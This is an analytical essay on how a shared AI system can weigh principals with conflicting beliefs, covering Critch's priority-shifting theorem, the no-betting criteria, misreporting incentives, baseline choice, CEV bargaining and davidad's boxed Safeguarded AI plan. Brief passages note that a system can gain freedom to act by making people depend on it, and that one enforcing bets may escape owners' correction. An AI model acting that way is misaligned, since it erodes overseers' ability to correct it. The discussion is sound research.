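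If a principal assigns probability zero to an observation that then occurs, her priority weight drops to zero permanently.

### What the principals must know and admit

The theorem assumes that the principals know the policy, and that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change her mind. Critch calls this assumption critical. If Nora learns that Sam has seen a photograph of the cake, she should probably move toward his view instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that a principal like Nora might give up some of her weight in exchange for the other's information, but he leaves designing such a trade for later work.

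The system also has to find out what the principals believe, and a principal can sometimes gain by lying. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought the rule prevented this, since a principal has an interest in supplying a model that predicts well, but that isn't true in general. Suppose Nora is 90% sure of red, Sam thinks red and green equally likely, and the starting weights are equal. If both are honest, a red cake gives Nora 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64 of the weight, which isn't quite enough for her to get it all, so the robot splits it. A green cake gives her 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17, and Sam gets it all. Nora expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, and Sam expects 25. If Nora instead claims to think the colours equally likely, the robot splits every cake and she gets 20.

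The example also shows that equal starting weights can leave a principal with less than an even split would give her. To avoid that, Nora and Sam would have to bargain over the weights after learning each other's beliefs, or set a minimum for what each of them expects to get.

Another referee doubted that people could, or would want to, state their beliefs precisely enough for the mechanism to work. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters a good deal for building the system. The rule requires each person's probability for the robot's next ten thousand camera images, and a person with a firm view about whether the roof will last may have no view about that.

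### The frozen lake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on FrozenLake, a small environment from OpenAI's Gym toolkit in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal square. They modified it to have two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on a neighbouring square it didn't aim for. The agent always sees where it is, and the only thing it can't see is which principal is right about the ice.

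They computed the policy with point-based value iteration, which approximates the best policy by working out values at a sample of the beliefs the agent might come to hold, in this case 331 of them. They then put the agent on ice that wasn't slippery. It set off toward goal 2, in the top-right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight clean moves in a row, and it turned down toward goal 1. Principal 1 had given each clean move probability 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each one multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by 1.25, and all eight multiplied them by 1.25^8, or about 6. Starting odds of 1 to 3, for instance, would have reached about 2 to 1.

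In a second run, the agent followed the same policy on slippery ice and slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered slipping impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. The two runs differ so much because a single slip refutes the belief that the agent never slips, while moves without a slip count only gradually against the belief that it sometimes does.

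Desai and colleagues worried that a losing principal might withdraw from the arrangement, so they also estimated the reward that principal would expect at each position along the route. For each estimate, they averaged the reward over 100 simulations of the rest of the journey, run under the losing principal's beliefs about the world. On the firm ice, principal 2's estimate stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, principal 1's estimate collapsed as soon as the first move slipped.

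Principal 2 loses out without making any obvious mistake. It believed that eight clean moves in a row had a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%, so it could reasonably attribute its loss to bad luck. Two governments in this position might not accept their system favoring one of them because of a run of luck, even if both had agreed to the arrangement.

The experiment is a weak test of whether the rule would suit real principals. The researchers built the agent to solve the coin problem, so its turning at some point mainly confirms that the calculation works. The referees asked for more experiments and for a world in which the agent can't see everything. One also objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the agent is given both models in advance and plans with them instead of learning from reward. A brief search for work from mid-2024 to 2026 found no extension of the theorem and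 no test on a larger problem.

### Older results on syndicates and markets

Critch and Russell write that none of the work they survey on agents with several objectives deals with principals who hold different beliefs. Economists had studied a closely related problem decades earlier, though Critch and Russell don't cite them. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, considered a syndicate, a group that shares the returns on a risky venture, and found a Pareto-optimal policy for paying dividends over time in one tractable case. The group acts like a single individual whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine the members' own. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, developed the theory further. A group with different beliefs cannot always be treated as one decision-maker, and economists took some time to settle when it can. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The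 Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result. They showed that contracts that share the proceeds linearly are sufficient for such a syndicate to exist, but necessary only for a special class of syndicates.

The closest parallel comes from research on whose beliefs survive in a market. In a conference draft, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study an economy of traders who differ in their beliefs and their patience. Trader i has a discount factor $\beta_i$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a benefit loses value for each period she has to wait. They show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, at every date t and after every history, this product is the same for all traders:

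$$\lambda_i\;\beta_i^{\,t}\;P^i(\text{history})\;u_i'(c_i).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the trader's starting weight and $u_i'(c_i)$ is the value to her of a little more consumption. The other two factors are her patience and the probability she gave to what has happened. Her starting weight times that probability is the priority weight in the theorem. A trader who predicted badly must have a high $u_i'(c_i)$ to compensate, so she consumes little.

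In this market, trading sets the weights. Traders buy securities that pay off in the events they think likely, and those who judge well get richer. Blume and Easley find that, in a simple case where traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, each trader's share of wealth changes by the same formula a Bayesian uses to update her confidence in rival theories. If one trader has correct beliefs, her share approaches 1.

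They measure a trader's long-run prospects by a survival index, $\log\beta_i$ minus the relative entropy, which measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. In their model, any trader whose index is below the highest one ends up with nothing. They credit earlier versions of this condition to Sandroni (2000) and to an article of their own. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of that article's more general results, a theorem about which traders vanish when they can learn and differ in patience, but the traders in the conference draft don't learn.

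The index implies that patience can make up for error. Suppose an event has a 50% chance in each period. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.90, while another thinks the chance is 60% and has a discount factor of 0.95. Their indexes are about −0.105 and −0.072, so the trader with the wrong belief ends up with everything.

If two traders tie for the highest index, neither wins for good. Each consumes almost everything for a lasting fraction of the time and almost nothing for another. The same would happen to Nora and Sam if they kept dividing cakes and half turned out to be red, because they would be equally wrong. Starting from even odds, three reds in a row would put the odds at 729 to 1 in Nora's favor, and Sam would get no cake until the greens caught up. A shared system whose principals predict about equally well could swing between them in this way for as long as it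 runs.

Critch's theorem covers a case these results leave out. Markets work through goods that people can divide and trade, but a robot may have to choose between actions that can't be divided or sold. Its actions also affect what it observes, and therefore which bets get settled.

### Principals who differ in patience

Under Blume and Easley's condition, priorities can also shift because principals differ in patience, even if they agree about the facts. Pitis (2023) studied this for AI agents in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. He notes that there is no reason to expect a married couple who share a household robot to be equally patient.

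His main example is a single agent with two objectives, work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, working every day is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, playing twice first is worth 3.18, and playing every day is worth 1.00. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again, and it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

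Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires that each objective and the combined one satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices match its preferences tomorrow, and that the combined objective rank two options equally whenever every individual objective does. If the discount factors can differ and every objective has nonzero weight, no set of fixed weights meets these conditions, because the combined discount factor would have to equal both the first objective's and the second's.

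The solution is to let the weights depend on history, by multiplying each objective's weight at every step by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts working.

This rule has the same form as the one for beliefs, except that the shift always favours the more patient principal, whatever the agent observes. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step and reach about 357 after ten. The impatient principal accepts this at the outset because he cares little about what happens later, though he will probably care when the time comes.

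Pitis thinks the agent shouldn't follow the original plan forever, because today's planners would then bind everyone who comes after them. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent applies each step's shift in the weights but also moves them part of the way back to their starting values. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten days. Following the original plan is worth 3.200 to the first day's planner, and making each day's choice on that day's weights alone is worth 2.635. When the weights move one tenth of the way back at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into playing every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 to the first planner. This keeps most of the original plan's benefit without letting the first planner control the distant future.

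When priorities shift because of beliefs, a designer could let a principal who had lost a long run of bets slowly regain influence. The policy would then no longer be Pareto-optimal by the principals' initial beliefs. Pitis objects to the construction of Desai and colleagues for a different reason. He argues that when the agent has better information than its principals, settling their bets gives a socially worse result, so he would first try to bring their probabilities together.

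## When agreement rests on incompatible beliefs

Nora and Sam both want the robot to bet the cake on its colour, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from an even split. But they agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about the colour, and at least one of those beliefs is badly wrong. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement that exists only because the parties hold incompatible beliefs. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it shaped much of the later work long before its publication.

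### A duel and a bridge

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back out. Each man rates winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which would kill him, at −5. If he believes his probability of winning is q, he expects q − 5(1 − q) from the duel, so he prefers to fight when q is above 5/6. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, and both prefer the duel.

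A referee who followed Critch's theorem would let the two men duel whatever weight each man was given, since each expects to gain by his own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place, because the men would not have agreed if their beliefs had been similar.

Mongin gives a less violent example. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich, fast-changing neighbour if the poor country's people agree. Some of them want to be rid of the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but their expectations conflict, so one group will be bitterly disappointed.

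Mongin argues that someone who decides for a group needs a reason to rank one option above another. The members' preferences are not a reason by themselves, since people may prefer something out of mere taste or without having considered its effects. So the decision-maker has to look at the members' reasons, and here those reasons contradict each other. Mongin concludes that the agreement counts neither for nor against building the bridge. Anyone who thinks that consent is a reason in its own right will reject his premise that preferences alone are not a reason.

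Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that if two people who maximise expected utility differ at all in their probabilities, and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite order, they agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of options.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals share the same probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) drops that assumption but still requires the system to respect the principals' unanimous preferences and to rank options by expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function of its own. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorial ones, in which the system takes its probabilities or its utilities from a single principal. If the system must also side with any principal who has a preference while the others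 are indifferent, no rule meets all the requirements.

Nora and Sam can show why. Suppose the robot gives red a probability p of its own, and puts weight a on Nora's utility and b on Sam's. Someone proposes a side bet. If the cake is red, Nora gains 1 and Sam loses 8, and if it is green, Sam gains 1 and Nora loses 8. Nora, who is 90% sure of red, expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Sam, who is 90% sure of green, expects the same. Both want the bet, so the robot has to want it too. Its own score for the bet is

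$$a(9p-8) + b(1-9p).$$

If p is anywhere from 1/9 to 8/9, neither bracket is positive and at least one is negative, so with positive weights the robot rejects the bet. If p is above 8/9, Nora's bracket is positive but never more than 1, while Sam's is below −7. If Sam's stakes are then multiplied by k, he still wants the bet, but the robot's score is below a − 7kb, which is negative once k is large enough. The robot can accept every such bet only if it sets b to zero and ignores Sam. It must then also adopt Nora's 90%, or it will reject some bet that she narrowly favours. If p is below 1/9, the same argument makes Sam the dictator.

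One can avoid the impossibility result by giving up either the Pareto condition or the requirement that the system have one set of probabilities and a utility function that doesn't change with the facts. Critch keeps the Pareto condition. His imaginary agent facing a coin toss counts Nora's utility if the coin lands one way and Sam's if it lands the other, which Mongin's set-up excludes. According to Mongin, most writers on the result prefer to give up the Pareto condition.

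### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the condition so that it applies only to lotteries, which they define as options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. The system must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the principals are. The duel is not a lottery, because the two men disagree about who will probably win.

This modest requirement fixes the form of the system's beliefs as well as its goals. The system's utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. Conversely, any system of this form meets the requirement. The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The proof for probabilities starts with an event to which every principal gives a probability of one half. One offer gives a good outcome if the event happens and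 a worse one if it doesn't, and a second offer swaps the two outcomes. All the principals are indifferent between the offers, so the system must be too, which means it also gives the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to events on which the principals disagree. The theorem allows negative weights, and even a dictator, unless stricter conditions are added.

With equal weights on both beliefs and utilities, the robot gives red a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It scores the bet at 30 in total and the split at 40, so it splits the cake. After one red cake, Bayes' rule shifts the weights on the two people's beliefs to 9 to 1 in Nora's favor, and the robot gives the next cake a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of being red. Nora's beliefs now have more influence on its predictions, but, unlike with Critch's robot, her utility keeps the same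 weight when it decides who gets the cake. Most people would probably want a committee to treat a good forecaster this way.

The drawback is that the robot refuses something both owners want. It will also sometimes act on a probability that neither of them holds, and if Nora is right about the cakes, Sam's error makes the robot's early forecasts less accurate.

### Tests for a bet

Averaging gives the system a complete ranking of its options. A designer who wants only a constraint can ask the narrower question of whether a proposed change is a real improvement or merely a bet. A constraint that blocked every deal between people who disagree would go too far. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) contrasts two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill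 thinks it is 1/3. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks it is only 30%, but he isn't averse to risk, and he invests the million in return for half the profit.

Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but Agnes and Barry's deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Barry expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million by his own estimate, and would expect to gain more by Agnes's. Ann and Bill's deal does depend on their disagreement, because no single probability makes both of them expect to gain.

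The *no-betting criterion* builds on this difference. A change from g to f passes if it meets two conditions. Every principal whom the change affects must prefer f by her own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of probabilities p, which nobody need actually hold, such that

$$\sum_s p(s)\,U^j(f(s)) > \sum_s p(s)\,U^j(g(s)) \quad\text{for every affected principal } j.$$

For the cake, f is the bet and g is the even split. If red has probability p, the bet is worth 30p to Nora and 30(1 − p) to Sam. Nora would need p above 2/3 to expect more than 20, and Sam would need p below 1/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails.

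By a theorem in the same paper, the probabilities in the second condition exist exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected principals, f has a higher weighted sum than g in some state of the world. With equal weights on Nora and Sam, the bet totals 30 whether the cake is red or green, while the split totals 40 in both cases. This one set of weights is enough for the bet to fail the test. This check requires the principals' utilities but not their beliefs.

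In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a *belief-neutral* criterion, which Gilboa and colleagues compare with their own. It uses every weighted average of the principals' beliefs, which here means every probability of red from 10% to 90%. A policy is belief-neutral inefficient if, whichever of these probabilities everyone shared, some other policy would be a Pareto improvement. That other policy may differ from one probability to the next. A policy is belief-neutral efficient if no alternative would be a Pareto improvement under any of these probabilities, and some policies are neither.

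The bet is inefficient by this standard if the robot can use lotteries. If the probability of red is 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each person, while the split is worth 20 to each. At 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Nora and 3 to Sam. A lottery that gives Nora the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise splits it is worth 27 to her and 6 to Sam. Similar lotteries beat the bet at every probability in between. The even split is belief-neutral efficient because nothing improves on it at any shared probability. The belief-neutral criterion therefore rules out the bet, whereas under the no-betting criterion the bet only fails to count as an improvement on the split.

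The two criteria can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose Abigail is certain that state 1 will occur and Bart is certain that state 2 will. Each can put their 2 units of income into a joint project. In state 1 it pays her 3 and him nothing, in state 2 it pays him 3 and her nothing, and in state 3, which both consider impossible, it pays each of them 4. Each is sure of getting back 3, though in state 1 or state 2 one of them will lose everything. The no-betting criterion approves the project because each would expect 7/3 if the three states were equally likely. The belief-neutral Pareto criterion doesn't rank the project above keeping the money, because no mixture of their beliefs gives state 3 any weight, and in the other two states the project pays a total of 3 for the 4 they put in. Gilboa and colleagues defend their more permissive rule by arguing that if one of two people must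 be wrong, both may be.

They admit that this openness has a drawback. Any bet passes if the possible states include a far-fetched one in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss. Whoever writes an AI system's list of possible states could therefore get a bet approved by adding one such state. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) closes this gap with a stricter test, under which each person must prefer the change according to everyone's actual beliefs, not just their own. The cake bet fails this test too, since Nora would expect only 3 from it by Sam's probabilities. But applying the stricter test requires knowing what those beliefs are.

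### Agreement among people who are not sure

The criteria so far assume that each principal assigns a single precise probability to every event. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition might be too narrow for people who lack precise probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (December 2025), Kurata and Nakamura find that such people can agree spuriously even when their beliefs are identical.

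In their example, the politicians Ann and Bob compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In state A the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in state B the values are swapped. Both consider any probability p of state A from 20% to 80% plausible, and each calls one option at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every plausible p. Ann expects 100p − 70 from the reform, which is positive when p is above 70%. Bob expects 30 − 100p, which is positive when p is below 30%. So neither can call the status quo at least as good as the reform.

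Kurata and Nakamura call the principle that a group should withhold judgment when all its members do *Pareto\**. Ann and Bob both withhold judgment on the reform, but its two payoffs add up to −40 in either state, so a group that counts them equally must prefer the status quo at any probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that this conflict is general. If the principals' tastes are different enough, a system that obeys Pareto\* has to ignore the tastes of all but one of them, unless those it counts share a single precise probability. Sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough, because Ann can withhold judgment on account of the high end and Bob on account of the low end.

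One repair applies the principle only to options whose outcomes the principals value in the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob would both gain 30 from the reform in state A and lose 70 in state B. Ann puts the chance of A between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, so the group can't either. It must therefore hold at least one belief that puts the chance of A below 70%, where the reform breaks even, and can't hold only Ann's most optimistic 80%. In general, whichever plausible belief each principal picks, the group must hold some weighted average of the beliefs picked.

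The example shows the risk of treating the lack of a firm preference as agreement to a change. A shared assistant might ask two owners whether they are sure they prefer the present arrangement, and count two answers of "not sure" as support for a change that would harm one of them whatever happened.

### The case for letting principals bet

People usually act on their own beliefs. A restaurant owner, for example, doesn't have to prove that the bank shares her view of the neighbourhood. If Nora and Sam each know what the other thinks and still want the bet, a robot that splits the cake follows a policy they both rejected in advance. It may also look presumptuous, since it knows no more about the colour than they do.

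The robot's defence is that it can refuse the bet without taking a side on the colour, because the refusal depends only on the fact that the two people's beliefs can't both be right. The dispute is over when to judge the policy, and by whose probabilities. *Ex ante*, by each person's own beliefs, the bet is better for both. *Ex post*, once the robot has seen one cake, neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the bet leaves the winner with 30 instead of 20 and the loser with nothing.

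Suppose the robot settles a separate bet on each of 100 cakes, and 50 turn out to be red. Nora and Sam each get 50 whole cakes, worth 1,500 to each of them if they add up their utility across cakes. Splitting every cake would have given each of them 2,000. Both would also have done better by splitting if the number of red cakes had been anything from 34 to 66. So a policy that both preferred at the start can leave both worse off at the end, an outcome that each had thought almost impossible.

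Refusing to bet can also leave both people worse off if it makes them give up on sharing. Suppose Nora and Sam would buy separate robots if this one refused, giving each of them 10. The bet passes the no-betting test against that alternative, since at a 50% chance of red it is worth 15 to each. For Critch's two nations, a shared system that settles a few bets between them may be far better, by any shared estimate, than an arms race. The test's result therefore depends on what the bet would replace and on the order of proposals. If the robot has already adopted the bet, the split won't pass the test as a replacement, because Nora and Sam still prefer the bet.

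Mongin's distinction between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty helps the bettors' case. He criticizes the Pareto principle, which requires an outside judge to follow what people prefer. Democratic sovereignty is the idea that what citizens decide together is legitimate because they decided it, and he doesn't think spurious agreement undermines that. By the same reasoning, a robot whose owners have knowingly told it to settle a bet is in a different position from one that has modelled their beliefs, noticed that they differ, and started allocating cake by colour. A designer could allow the first robot and forbid the second. Critch's theorem doesn't distinguish between them, because the policy is derived from utilities and probabilities alone.

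Gilboa and colleagues grant that someone could defend the right to bet on one's own beliefs, though they don't share that view. They can't imagine anyone defending it for an institution that manages other people's money, such as a pension fund whose low returns look good only under its own optimistic beliefs. They imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial trade to name a single set of probabilities under which nobody loses. The same requirement would suit AI systems that serve firms and governments. Unlike a couple gambling with their own cake, a government that lets a shared system shift priority based on the government's own forecasts is gambling with the interests of its citizens, many of whom may not share those forecasts.

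### Disagreement that survives discussion

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. Each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This assumption is stronger than it looks. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if Nora and Sam are both Bayesians and their disagreement about the cake is common knowledge, they must have started with different priors.

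Most disagreements are probably not like that, and people often differ because they have seen different things. Mongin gives the example of an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in a hundred is white. Nora and Sam each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The robot asks each of them separately whether the total number of white balls they drew is more likely to be even or odd, with zero counting as even. Because the other person's ball is almost certainly black, someone who drew a black ball will say even, and someone who drew a white ball will say odd.

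Suppose both say odd. Each is 99% sure, so any average of their probabilities is also 99%. But the robot can work out that each would say odd only after drawing a white ball, so there are two white balls and the number is even. If it tells each person the other's answer, both will see this and reverse their judgment.

The urn is also a counterexample to the rule that agreement should be respected wherever beliefs agree, since Nora and Sam agree about the probability. *Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 paper, raises this objection to the 2004 restricted Pareto condition under the name "complementary ignorance", which comes from Mongin and Marcus Pivato.

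A system that hears from its principals separately should pool what they know before it settles any bets, because some of the bets will then disappear. Critch and Russell say it is enough for their theorem that the system can't mediate the disagreement, but a system can't easily tell a disagreement that nobody can mediate from one that it has mediated badly. Gilboa and colleagues think the large volume of trading in financial markets suggests that beliefs differ in lasting ways, but it doesn't show that the traders have pooled all they know.

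### The loser's wish to withdraw

Once the robot has seen that the cake is red, Sam no longer wants the bet, because he now knows the colour and would rather have half a cake than none. Critch and Russell expect explicit bets to make contracts more attractive, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where the principals keep some control over the system after they create it, as they do with most real systems. The frozen-lake experiment measured how far the losing side's expected reward fell, but its principals could not leave.

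A partial commitment still leaves room for a smaller bet. Suppose either owner can call off the arrangement once the colour is known, leaving each with 12. The robot must then give the loser at least 12. If the cake is red, it can give Nora the whole cake with probability 0.4 and split it otherwise, which is worth 24 to her and 12 to Sam. If the cake is green, it does the reverse. Each person expects 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 12 = 22.8, which is less than the 27 from a full bet but more than the 20 from always splitting. In general, if calling off the arrangement is worth b to each owner, for any b up to 20, each expects 27 − 0.35b, and the gain from betting vanishes when b reaches 20.

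Even this smaller bet works only if Sam stays for the lottery. If he can also leave after the draw, he will do so whenever he loses, so the even split is the only stable division.

A system could enforce the bet by ignoring Sam's change of mind, and two parties who don't trust each other might want exactly that. But if its owners can't stop or correct the system when one of them has lost a bet, they also can't stop it when it malfunctions. Two states are unlikely to accept such a system for the sake of a few bets. It seems more realistic to cap the losses, so that a principal who has predicted badly would still rather stay than leave.

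### Honest reports

In the earlier example, Nora gained under Critch's rule by claiming to share Sam's belief, which makes the robot split every cake. Now suppose she gives red a probability of 60%, Sam gives it 10%, and they start with equal weights. If both are honest, she gets the whole cake when it is red. When it is green, her share of the priority falls to 0.4 / 1.3 = 31%, just under the third she needs for a split, so Sam gets the whole cake. She therefore expects 0.6 × 30 = 18 if she is honest, but she would get 20 by copying Sam's report again.

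She can do better with a smaller lie. If she reports 50%, a red cake still gives her 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% of the priority and the whole cake, but a green one leaves her with 0.5 / 1.4 = 36%, and the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, she can then expect 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, compared with 18 from an honest report. Any report from just above 20% to just below 55% has the same effect, so she only needs to lower her 60% to 54%. Her lie reduces Sam's expectation from 27, if both are honest, to 18, and Sam doesn't know why.

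Sam can lie as well. Either of them can always secure 20 by copying the other's report, because identical reports make the robot split every cake. Unless the reports put the robot exactly on a threshold, the even split is the only outcome that gives both of them at least 20 by their real beliefs, so every stable pair of reports leads to the split. For example, if Nora reports 45% and Sam reports one in three, neither can gain by changing. Their lies have cancelled the bet, and by their own beliefs both are worse off than they could be. A policy that gave Nora every red cake, and tossed a coin to decide whether to split each green one or give it to Sam, would be worth 22 to her and 22.5 to him.

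Critch's rule gave Nora a reason to claim a belief closer to Sam's, but averaging beliefs can give her a reason to claim one further from his. Suppose the robot will repair the roof if their average estimate of the probability of a leak is at least 50%. Nora wants the repair and thinks the probability is 60%, while Sam thinks it is 10%. If both report honestly, the average is 35% and the robot does nothing. If Nora claims 90%, the average reaches 50% and the robot repairs the roof.

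The no-betting test avoids both problems because it doesn't require principals to report their beliefs. It does require them to report how much each outcome is worth to them, and they can lie about that. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could prescribe the utility functions, within a range that suits the kind of investor. That may work for pension funds, where the outcomes are sums of money, but there is no standard utility function for a household or a state.

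## Better off than what, and who is counted

Even if Nora and Sam report their beliefs and utilities honestly, the robot can't tell whether a policy leaves anyone worse off until someone has chosen a baseline and decided whose losses count. The examples so far have mostly used the present arrangement as the baseline and counted only the two owners, but other choices are just as defensible and give different answers.

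### Five baselines for one robot

The robot's options were A, worth 20 to Nora and 2 to Sam; B, worth 8 and 7; C, worth 6 and 9; and the present arrangement, worth 5 to each. Suppose that before they bought the robot, Nora and Sam paid a cleaner who mostly helped Sam. They let the cleaner go, so the house would be filthy if the robot stood idle. If they stopped sharing, Nora could afford her own robot and Sam couldn't. They could also toss a coin for control of the robot, and Nora would choose A if she won, while Sam would choose C.

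| Baseline | Nora | Sam | Options that leave neither worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 5 | 5 | B, C, present arrangement |
| Robot stands idle | 3 | 1 | all four |
| No robot, cleaner stays | 4 | 8 | C |
| What each could secure alone | 7 | 3 | B |
| Coin toss for control | 13 | 5.5 | none |

Each baseline permits a different set of options, so arguing about the baseline is a way of arguing about the outcome. Nora should favour the idle robot, since it is the only baseline that permits A outright, and Sam should favour the world with the cleaner. No option is a Pareto improvement on the coin toss, even if the robot can use lotteries, because the toss is already a Pareto-optimal lottery between A and C.

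An idle robot is a different baseline from an absent one because Nora and Sam have adapted to owning a robot. The difference probably grows the longer people rely on a system. A firm that has dismissed its accountants would be much worse off if its AI system stopped than if it had never bought one. A system whose baseline is its own inaction therefore gains more freedom to act by making people depend on it.

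### Bargaining as if by lottery

The coin toss baseline appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), a well-known proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, should do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a system that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

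Some disagreements would probably survive all this. For those, Yudkowsky borrowed a device that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had designed for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In Bostrom's summary, reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the delegates act as if the chance of each action were proportional to its share of the votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea for moral theories, while in Yudkowsky's version the delegates represent people.

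The delegates bargain as if chance settled the vote, although it doesn't, and this protects minorities. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that without this pretence, a 51% majority that would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49% could vote for it. When delegates act as if any vote might win, the majority has to offer the minority something. Yudkowsky liked the parliament for a similar reason. A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could use its influence on that one question, and most people wouldn't care enough to resist.

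But Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argued that the same pretence gives power to people who want to harm others. His case involves billions of people and a few fanatics who want the AI to torment everyone else. A reviewer of his post suggested that five people, a cake and some spanking would be enough to show the problem. To put numbers on that example, suppose each of the first four people values a whole cake at 3. The fifth doesn't care about cake and wants to see the others spanked hard, which is worth 10 to him and −10 to each of them. If chance picks one of the five to decide, each of the first four expects 3/5 − 10/5 = −1.4, and the fifth expects 10/5 = 2. Compared with that lottery, a light spanking for all four, worth −1 to each of them and 4 to him, is an improvement for everyone, even though nobody was going to spank them before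 the parliament met.

The delegates represent what people sincerely want, so the fifth person isn't bluffing. The lottery gives bargaining power to people who want to do harm. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% then expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, so they would do better to give up the entire future in return for being left alone. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, they would expect −9.01 and would accept something much worse than nothing to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

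A defender of the parliament could hope that nobody would still want such things after learning everything and thinking it over. Nobody can check that now, and a procedure that fails if one person in a hundred still wants them seems far too fragile for decisions about everyone's future.

### A world without superintelligence

The AI researcher who writes as davidad uses a random dictator more cautiously. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023) sets out a plan called Safeguarded AI, in which people keep a superintelligence in a box and take out only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet safety criteria. The list has been influential enough that *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts research agendas by the problems on it.

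According to its last item, the builders have an ethical obligation to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". The practical reason he gives is that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. He proposes accepting different models and specifications from all the stakeholders, then searching for a bargaining solution, with a "random dictator" policy as the point of comparison.

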